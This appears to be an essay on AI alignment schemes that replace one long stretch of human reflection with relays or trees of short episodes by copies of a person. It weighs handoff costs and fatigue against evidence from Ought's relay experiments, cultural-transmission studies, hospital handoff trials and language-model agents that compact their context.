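Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, arranges short episodes without starting from a brain scan. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organization, calls QACI its best candidate for a formal goal, meaning a goal written entirely in mathematics for an AI to pursue.

QACI starts with a real person at a computer, before anyone has launched the AI. The computer generates a very large random file, which the person reads. Some time later, the person writes an answer in a second file. The time between the two files is called the interval. In reality the first file contains only noise, but the mathematics is about what the person would have answered if it had contained a question.

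In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake describes how to turn this single interval into a long reflection. The first question is fixed in advance and might be a request for an action that saves the world. The person thinks about it and writes an answer, which becomes the question for another run of the same interval. This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase, such as "okay, i'm done for sure:", followed by a mathematical formula that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI then looks for an action with a high expected score.

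This relay uses a different kind of snapshot. Every episode begins at the same moment in the same person's life, and only the question file changes. The relay has no counter, so it ends when a version of the person declares it finished. By default each answer leads to one more interval, but Leake would also let the person call several at once, which would make a tree, or describe some other process to take over entirely.

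Most of the technical work goes into defining the replacement. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson define mathematically how to locate the original file among all possible worlds, replace it with another file of the same length, and find the person's answer in the future of the altered world. A long, distinctive signature marks the answer so that nothing else can be mistaken for it. As in Christiano's 2012 proposal, the AI would only have to estimate the result.

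The design has two advantages for keeping a long reflection sane. The person spends each interval in their own life, with their own body, friends and office, which is much less strange than a simulated room with no visitors. The AI also has little opportunity to manipulate them, because the interval ends before the AI exists and the AI does not write the questions. Some strangeness remains, because a person who opens the file and finds readable text instead of noise learns at once that they are inside a hypothetical, and may have trouble taking the rest of the week seriously.

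### Whether a tree equals one long thinker

People often describe HCH as a substitute for a person thinking for a very long time. In his post, Christiano calls it the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment." Barnes told Filan that it gives one version of what a human would answer "if they thought more and had more resources."

In an online discussion with several researchers in the field, one skeptic asked where this idea came from and saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything of the kind. To them, HCH seemed more like an infinite bureaucracy in which everyone has underlings who think for a short time, those underlings have underlings of their own, and nobody thinks about anything for long.

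Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, replied with the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, she would visit every neighborhood in every candidate city and judge each one for safety, price, walkability and so on. With enough clones, she could send one to check each feature of each neighborhood and have others combine their reports. For example, two hundred cities with thirty neighborhoods each and twenty features per neighborhood would require 120,000 checks. At an hour per check, one person would need about sixty working years, while the clones would need an hour plus some time to combine their reports.

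The example works because the checks are independent, so a clone in one city doesn't need to know what a clone in another has seen. The skeptic took this to mean that the argument assumes problems can be divided up, and Cotra agreed that it does for the questions that matter to the larger plan. She also accepted that nobody inside HCH thinks for a long time, and said she had only meant that HCH might bring the same benefits as long thinking.

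Two other replies made more modest claims. Christiano said that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as like a human thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether all will go well. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison did not need to be literally true. For his purposes, it would be enough if a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. A business owner who cannot write a good contract might manage it after a year of studying law, and perhaps an enormous number of copies of the owner could manage it without the studying. Kennaway, in the comments on Christiano's post, had nearly the opposite worry. He suspected that a well-behaved HCH would give only the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster.

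Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* helps explain why the two sides talked past each other. People treat HCH as an attempt to define enlightened judgment, as a partial design for a real system, or as a model of computation, and each has its own standard of success. Shimi contrasts HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. That proposal stipulates the result of long thought and gives no instructions for building anything. HCH describes a structure that someone could try to approximate, so its supporters have to argue that the structure would produce the same result.

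Shah's weaker claim seems sufficient for contracts, because a lawyer can read a contract and judge whether it is good. It is harder to apply to a reflection on values, where there may be no expert to compare with. Some of what people hope to gain from ten thousand years of reflection may also come from how it changes the thinker, and a copy in a tree changes only as much as anyone does in a day. But Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means either. If no unedited person could last that long, the tree can only be compared with someone whose designers have already altered them.

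## What passes between copies and what it costs to take over

A fresh copy knows about earlier episodes only through the handoff. A short handoff loses most of the earlier work, but a long one leaves the copy spending its episode reading, so designers have to decide what is worth passing on.

### What to write down

Suppose a copy has spent a week considering whether it can be right to break a promise to someone who has died. The shortest useful handoff is its conclusion, "sometimes yes", which takes a second to read. But the next copy then has to either trust that conclusion or repeat the week's work.

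Adding the reasons lets the successor check the answer, but checking takes time too. Suppose it takes a tenth as long as the original work, and every copy checks everything before it. Checking ten weeks of accumulated work would then take up a copy's whole week, so the relay could never get past ten weeks of thinking, however many copies it used. Copies must therefore take most of what they read on trust, and confidence levels help them decide what to check. For example, a copy that reads "about 60% sure, mostly because of the argument about wills" knows to check that argument first.

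Recording failed attempts matters more here than in an ordinary research group, where a new colleague brings new ideas. Each fresh copy is the same person on the same morning and will probably have the same ideas in much the same order. If the most natural approach to the promise question fails and no copy records the failure, copy after copy could spend three days rediscovering it. A one-line note could prevent this: "I tried explaining it by harm to the survivors, but that fails if nobody else knew of the promise."

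The writer should also list open questions in the notes, along with which one they would have tackled next and why. Without that, a long list is not much use to the next copy.

Copies have a large advantage as writers because they know their reader extremely well. They can use private abbreviations, or say that an argument has the same flaw as something a friend said at dinner years ago, and the reader will understand. "60% sure" means the same thing to writer and reader. The advantage shrinks as the reflection goes on, because ideas from later episodes have no counterpart in the shared memories and the writer has to explain them from scratch.

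### How much of the week is left

The following model is homemade, and its inputs are guesses. Let T be the working hours in an episode, r the hours a copy spends reading the notes, and w the hours it spends writing its own. The share of the episode left for new thinking is

1 − (r + w)/T.

A copy that works ten hours a day for a week has T = 70. If reading takes 7 hours and writing takes 3.5, the useful share is 1 − 10.5/70, or 85%. A ten-thousand-year relay would then contain about 8,500 years of new thinking. Designers could probably accept this, since making up the missing time would take less than sixteen hours at a million times human speed.

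The reading is unlikely to stay at 7 hours. Suppose the notes start out blank, each copy adds one minute of reading, or about 250 words, and nobody deletes anything. A 70-hour week contains 4,200 minutes, so even ignoring writing time, reading fills the whole week after 4,200 episodes, about 80 years into the reflection. Reading would take up about half of those 80 years, so the relay would produce about 40 years of new thinking, and none in the remaining 9,920 years.

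The notes would be about a million words long by then, less than twice the length of *War and Peace*, which is short for 80 years of reflection. Each copy could add only about two words if the notes had to last through all 521,800 episodes without being cut.

### Keeping the notes short

The most obvious solution is to condense the notes. The designers could cap them at 7 hours of reading, about as long as an ordinary book, and require any copy that adds a paragraph to cut one. The useful share would then stay at 85% indefinitely, but each new minute of reading would displace one 420th of the notes. If copies chose their cuts at random, half of any week's contribution would be gone in less than six years, and almost all of it within a century.

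Copies shortening the notes they pass on would keep the conclusions that later work relied on. They would cut failed attempts first, then the reasons for the conclusions. After a few centuries the notes might resemble a textbook, with plenty of results but little of the history that would help a reader see where those results could be wrong.

An index discards nothing. If each index page lists fifty entries, four levels of pages can cover 6.25 million documents, so a copy could find any week's notes from the ten thousand years by reading four pages. However, it will only find what it thinks to look for, and someone about to repeat an old mistake usually doesn't know there is one to look up. Early copies would also choose the headings before anyone knew which distinctions mattered, so some later copies would have to spend their episodes reorganizing the index instead of thinking about ethics.

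Designers could also divide the notes by subject and have each copy read only the notes on its own subject. With twenty subjects, the notes would take twenty times as long to fill a week of reading, or about 1,600 years. With 125 subjects, they would take the full ten thousand years, but each copy would read less than 1% of them. A copy working on punishment might never learn that a copy working on free will had undermined its main assumption.

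Somebody has to put the subjects back together, and that person needs to read about all of them. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, similarly argues that in general, more researchers speed up progress only if the work splits into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time and then usefully recombine. A second copy of the same paper adds nothing, and there is a real risk of such duplication when all the researchers are copies of the same person.

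A sensible design would mix these methods. Each copy might read ten pages on the whole reflection and a hundred on its own subject, with an index to everything else. Some information would still be lost at every handoff, and the model has no term for that loss.

### Thinking that may not fit into notes

A more basic objection is that some thinking might not work if it is cut up, however good the notes are. One version came up in 2025 in reply to the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer. In the comments on his essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Clymer described a way to get very long stretches of trustworthy work out of AI systems that simulate top researchers. In his example, an AI that simulates Yudkowsky working for three months would create one that simulates him working for six months, which would create a twelve-month version, and so on up to many decades. To get from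 three months to six, he suggested, many three-month copies could work together to produce what a six-month version might have produced.

A commenter replied that this was "very blatantly not viable-in-general". They pointed out that many computations can't be made much faster by running them in parallel unless the number of workers grows exponentially. Letting the copies work one after another doesn't fully solve the problem, because each copy can pass only a limited amount of information to the next. The commenter thought there were "presumably plenty" of computations that would be impossible if everything had to pass through a narrow channel every few steps.

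A cellular automaton is a simple example of both difficulties. It can be a row of a million squares, each black or white. At every step, a rule determines each square's new color from its current color and its neighbors' colors. A thousand workers can share the updating within a step. But for some rules, nobody knows a much faster way to find out what the row looks like after a billion steps than to go through the steps in order.

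Now suppose that workers take turns, one day each, and can leave a note describing only a thousand squares. The next worker can't continue, because the other 999,000 squares also affect what happens next. If the row started in a simple pattern, a worker could instead write down that pattern, the rule, and the number of steps so far. This short note would leave nothing out, but the next worker would have to redo all the steps from the beginning, which would soon take more than a day. A copy that inherits only the original question and a one-line conclusion is in a similar position.

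The point about parallel work mainly affects trees. A relay runs in order anyway, so the narrow channel matters more there. Having each copy act as a single logic gate in a larger machine might get around this limit, but the commenter anticipated that idea and objected that combining many safe parts does not generally produce a safe whole.

I think the objection refutes the claim that short episodes can always replace one long thinker, but it leaves open whether they can do so for moral reflection. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that several kinds of problem are inherently serial, meaning that later steps depend on earlier ones in ways that no shortcut can avoid. They include cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions, and answering mathematical questions, which is probably the closest of these to philosophy. But this is a hypothesis about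 the hardest cases, so a parallel method might still handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer.

It is hard to say whether "close enough" is good enough for a reflection on values. A slightly wrong answer about how much animals matter could have enormous consequences if an AI acted on it everywhere.

Moral thought has always depended on limited handoffs, because people die and their successors know only what they wrote, said or taught. It is somewhat reassuring that the case against slavery still developed over generations, though nobody lived through all of it. Those handoffs were worse than the ones between copies in at least one way, since the readers were different people who often misunderstood the writers. But each person had decades to think, and most learned from living teachers as well as from books. So history supports long episodes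 with some contact between generations better than it supports week-long episodes by copies that have no contact with each other.

In his reply, Clymer did not dispute the theory. He called his proposal "very suboptimal" and said he had meant it to illustrate how safety could survive many handoffs. He expected AI agents to find more efficient methods eventually. The commenter also claimed that Ought had tried roughly this and that it "did not work at all". That is too harsh, since people in Ought's relay programming experiment solved some problems, though less efficiently than one person working alone.

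### Letting copies meet

If written notes don't convey enough, the operator can also let copies talk to each other. For example, each copy might spend its first day with its predecessor and its last day with its successor. That uses 20 of its 70 hours, leaving at most 71% of the week for new thinking, compared with 85% with notes alone. But the new copy can ask about whatever the notes left unclear, and the old copy can correct a misunderstanding before it wastes a week of work.

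Overlap between copies barely affects endurance, because nobody has to live longer than a week. But the incoming copy can get a first-hand account of only the previous week, since the outgoing copy knows about earlier weeks only from what it read or heard.

Pointers like those in strong HCH would let copies consult predecessors from further back. A later copy puzzled by the notes from week 3,000 could wake the copy who wrote them and ask about them for an hour. If each visit started from the same saved state, no run would last more than a week and an hour, but the woken copy would not remember previous visits and might have to give the same explanation hundreds of times.

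### Apprenticeship

Conversation works best when the new copy knows what to ask. Some of what the old copy has learned, such as a sense of which arguments are worth pursuing, may be hard to put into words, but the new copy might pick it up by watching. In an apprenticeship, each copy could live for eight weeks, spending four as an assistant and four in charge. Somebody is always in charge, so the reflection takes no longer. But the operator has to run two copies at once, and each copy spends half its life learning.

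It seems an ordinary person could easily bear eight weeks of company and interesting work. But the training might grow longer than four weeks. A doctoral student today often needs five years to reach the edge of one small subject. If the copies make real progress, their apprentices could eventually need decades of training, and the designers would have to ask again whether the person could endure it.

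### Saved experts

The operator can train one copy of an emulation for three years, save it, and start every later episode from this saved expert instead of from the original snapshot. Each new episode then begins with someone who already knows the subject, including whatever they could never have written down, so the training doesn't have to be repeated for each copy as it does for each human student.

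Reading takes up far more time than training. At seven hours per week, it adds up to about a thousand years over a ten-thousand-year relay, while training an expert takes three years and doesn't have to be repeated, however many copies are run.

Each copy of the expert wakes up remembering three years in the simulation. If the expert was bored or lonely when the operator saved it, every later copy will start out bored or lonely too. This depends on the expert's age, not on the number of episodes.

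The expert's age could become a serious problem, because keeping it up to date means adding to its memories. Suppose the designers give the latest expert three more years of training once a century. After ten thousand years, it would have about three hundred years of memories from inside the simulation. The designers would then have a slower version of the continuous reflection they wanted to avoid. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete after about that much experience.

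They could instead go back to the starting snapshot every century and train a new expert with better teaching materials. Nobody would then have more than about three years of memories from the simulation, and training would take only 3% of the time. The new expert would have to learn everything important in three years, but that is a much looser limit than a week. Even if the notes grew by a minute of reading per week and nobody condensed them, reading them all at the end of the ten thousand years would take about 2.4 years.

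On these numbers, I think retraining from the original snapshot is the best of the richer handoffs. It still needs someone who can stay well for three years without an edit, which is a lot to ask. Cosmonaut Valeri Polyakov's 437-day spaceflight is the longest on record, and he had crewmates and a planned return date. The designers would also rely on one training run for a century of episodes, so they would want to examine each expert carefully before using it.

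### How long an episode should last

Making each episode longer is simpler than any of these arrangements. The table below uses the same guesses as before, and its third column assumes 10.5 hours of reading and writing per episode. The last column instead assumes that uncut notes take one more minute to read for each week of work, and it ignores writing time.

| Length of episode | Episodes in 10,000 years | Share left for new thinking | Years until notes fill an episode |
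|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3.65 million | None | 11.5 |
| One week | 521,800 | 85% | 80 |
| One month | 120,000 | 97% | 350 |
| Three months | 40,000 | 99% | 1,050 |
| One year | 10,000 | 99.7% | 4,200 |

An episode of one ten-hour day is too short even to finish the reading and writing. Lengthening episodes from a week to a month recovers most of the lost time, but extending them from three months to a year recovers very little. After that, longer episodes mainly let the copy read more and hold more of the problem in mind at once.

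By these measures longer is always better, because the model leaves out fatigue. To include it, suppose a copy's productivity falls steadily from its full level at the start to nothing after L hours, and that each handoff costs c hours of reading and writing. The useful share of an episode is then about

1 − c/T − T/(2L),

which is highest when T = √(2cL).

If a copy would be useless after two years (about 7,300 working hours) and a handoff takes 10.5 hours, the best episode length is about 390 hours, or five and a half weeks. If a handoff takes a full 70-hour week because the subject has become harder to pick up, the best length is a little over fourteen weeks. The best length grows with the square root of the time it takes a copy to become useless, so a guess about fatigue that is wrong by a factor of four changes the best length by only a factor of two.

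Some people probably wouldn't decline steadily, and might work well for a year and then suddenly break down. Designers who worried about this would want to end episodes well before the point where anyone had broken down in testing, even if that made the process less efficient. For the same reason, Clymer's doubling scheme would not suit an unedited emulation for long. After eight doublings, a three-month episode would last 64 years.

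Episodes can vary in length. A copy that checks a single argument might need only a few days, while one that combines twenty subjects might need six months. The other copies in the relay would not have to live that long.

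## Experiments in which people hand over unfinished work

Nobody has tested handoffs between copies of a person, so any estimate of what is lost in a handoff has to start from experiments in which one ordinary person takes over from another. Researchers have run such experiments with programming puzzles, film reviews, video games and a wheel on a track, and hospital staff hand over patients to one another every evening.

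### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought ran the experiment most like a relay of short episodes. Ben Goldhaber, who led it, gave programmers puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people usually solve by writing a program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the document and the editor. The relay ended when a player got the right answer, which the website could check.

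103 programmers volunteered and started 40 problems. They put in about 48 hours of work and solved four. (Ought's progress report from the time gives 98 users and 47 hours, spread over 281 turns.) Ought thought that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems.

This comparison is unfair to the relay, and Ought did not claim it was rigorous. The average problem got about seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, so many of the unsolved problems may have run out of players. Some players could not have solved these problems under any conditions. Others might have improved with practice, since people took several turns to learn to leave the next player in a good position instead of getting as far as they could themselves. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less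 efficient than one person at this kind of problem.

The individual failures are more informative than the score. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes. If nobody trims the notes, they can grow long enough within an afternoon that reading them takes a whole ten-minute episode, though they might take eighty years to fill a week-long one.

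The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. On one puzzle about primes, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, and ten minutes was enough to write one.

The longest chain had 41 players, who were trying to count pandigital step numbers, which contain all ten digits and in which each digit differs from the next by one. The program recorded which digits had appeared so far, but one faulty line marked the first digit as missing. A program with this bug would not count 9,876,543,210, because its only 9 comes first. The bug remained until the end of the chain, after nearly seven hours of work, and was probably one reason the chain failed. Nobody could find it in ten minutes, since the problem and the program were both complicated.

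A small test might have exposed the bug without anyone having to understand the whole program. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, so a program that found none had to be wrong. Ought thought three strategies had helped: writing tests for each part of the problem, spending part of each turn simplifying the notes for the next player, and keeping a list that separated tasks ready to start from those still too vague.

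Some chains succeeded or came close. Three players were enough to solve a puzzle called Prize Strings. On another puzzle, the answer after thirteen attempts was off by only about one part in a hundred million, though Ought counted it as unsolved.

Ought also tried trees, using reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In most of these sessions, a participant had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. Ought came to think that the time limit was partly to blame, because it made people frantic, and that limiting how much each person could read and write would be better. This is mildly encouraging for week-long episodes, in which nobody has to rush.

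### Judging arguments one step at a time

A tree also needs copies who can tell a good argument from a bad one when they see only a small part of it. Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using Roger Ebert's film reviews. Someone who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. They then made the best case they could for the claim, using subclaims that were each backed by a few short quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to rebut each step.

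The judges never saw the review. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be true. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and had to assume that the subclaims were true. The system accepted a claim only if every step in its case passed.

Ought analyzed 49 of these cases and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, as they should have. With the full two-level case, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. That would be a respectable result for a cautious judge, who would rather reject a good argument than accept a bad one.

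However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on whether the system used the average judgment or the most skeptical one. Under another reasonable rule, it accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Ought also found no clear difference between two-level cases and simpler, single-level ones. That is a problem for the tree, since its supporters hope that adding levels will let it handle harder questions.

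Many of the mistakes came from evidence that was lost when a review was cut into short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favor described them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Ebert meant immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell their ages from scattered remarks (one of them had finished college), but no single short quotation could correct the impression. True claims had the same problem. If a critic spends two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, it is hard to find one sentence that proves the film is avant-garde.

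Judges also failed to notice when part of a claim had no support, and they made this error in eight of the nine false claims they accepted. It is particularly worrying for moral philosophy, where a bad argument often consists of sensible steps and one unsupported step that is easy to miss.

When every step must pass, longer sound arguments are more likely to be rejected. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in ten. The two-level cases had 4.2 steps on average, so a sound case of that size would pass about 64% of the time. One with a hundred steps would almost never pass. Designers would have to make the judges much more reliable or add a way to repair rejected steps within the tree, and either would take more work.

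These experiments were exploratory. Ought listed many flaws in them, including that its own staff wrote the claims and the cases, and it planned larger experiments. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update. Nobody replied to explain what had happened.

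### Chains that kept up with one learner

Short turns sometimes give better results. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), 80 people in ten chains of eight played ten simple video games without being told the rules. Each person had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received from the previous player and passed it on. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

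The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. The researchers also had data on people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average solo player after using about the same number of lives. Replacing players when they died seems to have hindered the chains very little.

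The size of the problem probably contributed more to the failure of Ought's relay than its ten-minute turns did, since the turns in these games were even shorter. Most people finished all ten games in under an hour, or less than six minutes per game. The typical message grew from two sentences at the start of a chain to six at the end, so the next player could read it in seconds. Players could also find out almost at once whether the advice was right, so a bug could not stay hidden for 41 turns.

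The messages also made the chains robust to individual failures. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that their predecessor had beaten completely. The chain often recovered with the very next player, because the player who failed had left most of the message unchanged. People who did well changed the message more than people who did badly.

The authors caution that separate messages might have worked less well, because each player started from the previous message and could edit it, which makes it easy to preserve knowledge. They add that solo players with unlimited lives might have taken more risks than they would have with two lives. In *Language and Experience*, a follow-up with 120 players, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) again found that written advice from an earlier player speeds up learning. The advice helped people avoid dangerous moves and make important discoveries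 sooner.

For some problems, a relay loses nothing. Suppose a thousand people want to know how often a biased coin lands heads. Each flips it once, adds the result to a running tally and hands over the tally. The last person then knows as much about the bias as someone who flipped the coin a thousand times, because the tally leaves out only the order of the flips, which doesn't matter.

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, asked what happens if people garble the tally. Their simulated learners tried to estimate the chances of three outcomes, which were really 70%, 20% and 10%. Each one saw a single outcome and passed on a belief through a channel that could carry only so many bits of information. The quality of the handoff turned out to matter in a very uneven way:

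- Below about seven bits, later learners did worse than the first one, because they inherited confident but mistaken beliefs.
- Between roughly seven and a half and ten bits, many chains dipped, recovered for several generations and then stopped improving.
- Above ten bits, they learned almost as well as if communication had been perfect, although the channel still made some errors.

So a relay can tolerate some loss at each handoff, but slightly more loss might stop progress altogether. Designers might not be able to tell from the first few episodes which side of this threshold a relay is on, since chains in the middle range can improve for a while before they stall.

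Poor notes probably do less harm in practice than in the model, because the model's learners have to start from what they receive, while a real person can throw away notes that seem useless. More importantly, the model makes the relay look better than it should, because a tally is a complete summary of the evidence, and nobody knows of anything similar for a week of thinking about ethics.

### Inheriting a theory

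A chain can also make progress that nobody in it understands. Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues showed this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a meter long. Fourteen chains of five students in Lille, France, tried to make the wheel go faster by moving a weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

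The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its center of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. A wheel that is heavier at the top and on the downhill side gets a better start. The best wheels compromise between these two effects.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 meters per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, with a maximum possible speed of about 154. After the five attempts, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, so the students' understanding of the wheels had not improved.

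Another fourteen chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the center of mass, and only six got one that covered both. The other 18 got something irrelevant.

The incomplete theories changed what people tried. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They scored better than students without a theory on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the center of mass. Students who had read about the center of mass showed the reverse pattern. Some students with no theory happened to test only balanced wheels, and their understanding was uneven in the same way as that of the students who had read about inertia. This suggests that the theories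 hindered learning mainly by limiting what students tried.

This did not make the wheels worse, because only two factors were involved and knowing more about one made up for knowing less about the other. Derex and his colleagues point out that this would be unlikely in a problem with many factors. Ethics has many, and a note such as "it all comes down to consent" could keep later copies from examining the others for a long time.

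Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that imperfect understanding is still some understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that were bad in every respect. This seems right, and it makes the result a little less strange. But the students also had a timer, which showed after every attempt whether the wheel had got faster. A reflection on values has no such independent measurement, so if copies stop understanding why their predecessors reached a conclusion, the conclusion could get worse for centuries without anyone noticing.

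One precaution would be to give some copies, perhaps every tenth, the question and the facts but none of the earlier conclusions. If one of these copies reasoned in a different direction, the others would have a reason to re-examine those conclusions. This would take up a tenth of the thinking time, and more if the uninformed copies mostly repeated old mistakes.

### Long shifts or more handoffs

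Hospitals must choose between having one doctor work on a case for a long time and having several work on it in shorter turns. A resident (a doctor in training) can stay with a patient for 24 hours and get very tired, or hand the patient over to a rested colleague who knows less about the case. Shorter shifts mean more handoffs and so more chances for miscommunication, a leading cause of serious medical errors.

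Better handoffs seem to help a lot. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied nine hospitals that trained their residents to use a standard format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, where the incoming doctor repeats the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per hundred admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before the training.

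The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so it cannot prove that the training caused the improvement, as The Hospitalist (2015) noted. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat.

Four of the five parts of I-PASS would fit easily into written notes for a copy. The last part, in which the receiver repeats the information back, is another reason to let copies meet, because a copy who reads notes after their author has gone has nobody to repeat them to.

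Trials of shift length have given much less consistent results. In an early trial, residents made 36% more serious errors on schedules with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more than on schedules that limited shifts to 16 hours. Two large national trials later found little difference. FIRST, which studied surgical training programs, found that shift limits made no difference to deaths or serious complications. iCOMPARE, which studied internal medicine, found no meaningful difference in deaths within 30 days between programs that kept the 16-hour limit for first-year residents and programs that could let them work up to 28 hours.

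In the third large trial, ROSTERS, residents made more serious errors without 24-hour shifts, the opposite of what the investigators expected. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, had six pediatric intensive care units try schedules with and without these shifts, in random order, for eight months each. Observers followed the residents around the clock. Without the long shifts, residents slept almost four hours more per week and did better on tests of alertness, but they made 97.1 serious errors per thousand patient-days, compared with 79.0 when they worked the long shifts.

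The increase in handoffs doesn't explain the pattern of errors well. The number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals, but errors clearly rose at only three, and at one they fell by about three quarters.

Workload explains the result better. Most of the hospitals did not hire enough extra residents to cover the shorter shifts, so the average resident had 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. The early trial, which favored short shifts, had added a fourth resident to every three. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. But this estimate is too unstable to settle the question, because sorting workloads into four groups gave a reduction of only 26%, and sorting them into three gave an increase of 32%.

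A 2025 review, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, found that randomized trials disagreed even about whether shorter shifts make residents less tired. One found fewer lapses of attention, while several others found no difference in sleepiness or fatigue. Another found that doctors' thinking was impaired after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift.

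For a relay of copies, the workload problem mostly disappears. Starting another copy takes only computer time, so no copy has to take on too many questions because there was no money for a colleague. If workload explains the bad result in ROSTERS, the trial is only weak evidence against short episodes. But all these trials compare shifts of roughly 16 hours with shifts of 24. They are about missed sleep, which would not be the problem for a person who had spent two hundred years on ethics and slept well every night.

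### Copies in place of strangers

Some of what went wrong in these experiments should be less of a problem for copies of one person. Ought's players varied a lot in skill and could not be sure how competent the previous player was. Copies would find each other's notes easier to read, and they would know how careful their predecessor usually is and which mistakes to expect. The player who had trouble with the ten-page document also said that the relay felt a lot like returning to a project of their own after a break. That similarity is encouraging, but the player added that returning to one's own work is also slow if the notes don't say what to do next.

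Ought's players needed several turns to get used to working for the benefit of the next player. This problem is easier to solve for copies than for different people, because every copy starts with what the person learned before the operator saved the starting snapshot. The person could probably learn to work this way in a few months of relay games with friends.

A relay of copies would lose other advantages of a mixed group. In the video games, a chain could recover from a weak player because the next one might be much better, and the strongest players did most of the rewriting. Copies of one person don't differ in ability, so they would bring the same weaknesses to every episode, with no unusually strong member to make up for them.

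The 41-player bug shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of the 40 players after the one who wrote it had an independent 5% chance of noticing it. The bug would then survive the whole chain only about 13% of the time. But if the players had all been copies of the person who wrote it, they would probably have read the line the same way and found it equally natural. Forty more readings would then have added little to the first, and even 400 might easily have missed the bug.

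The same applies to Ought's judges. They disagreed so much that the system became unreliable, but their disagreement also showed which steps were doubtful. Identical copies given the same step would agree perfectly, whether or not they were right. The operator could ask one copy to defend the step and another to attack it, which would bring out some of the doubts the person is capable of having. To find doubts that this person couldn't have, the designers would need snapshots of several people. They could let someone new take over every few weeks, but the notes would then have to make sense to a stranger again.

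## Language models that work in short contexts and leave notes

Nobody can experiment on identical copies of a person, but companies run identical copies of language models every day. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and every new session starts from the same weights. The model has access to earlier sessions only through the text it is given. The weights correspond to the starting snapshot, a session to an episode, and the text to the handoff. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each one arrives with no memory of the last shift.

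Developers split up long tasks partly because a model's context, the text it can take in at once, has a maximum length, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of words). Models also get worse as the context fills up, often long before they reach the limit. This is usually called *context rot*, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) treats it as a reason why agents on long tasks have to shorten their history. Context rot is roughly equivalent to fatigue, so researchers can compare one long stretch of work with many short ones.

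### A relay for math problems

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, had a model reason in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, or nearly 20 textbook pages. After each chunk, software deleted everything except the question, roughly the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which might contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continued from what remained. Five chunks gave it 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

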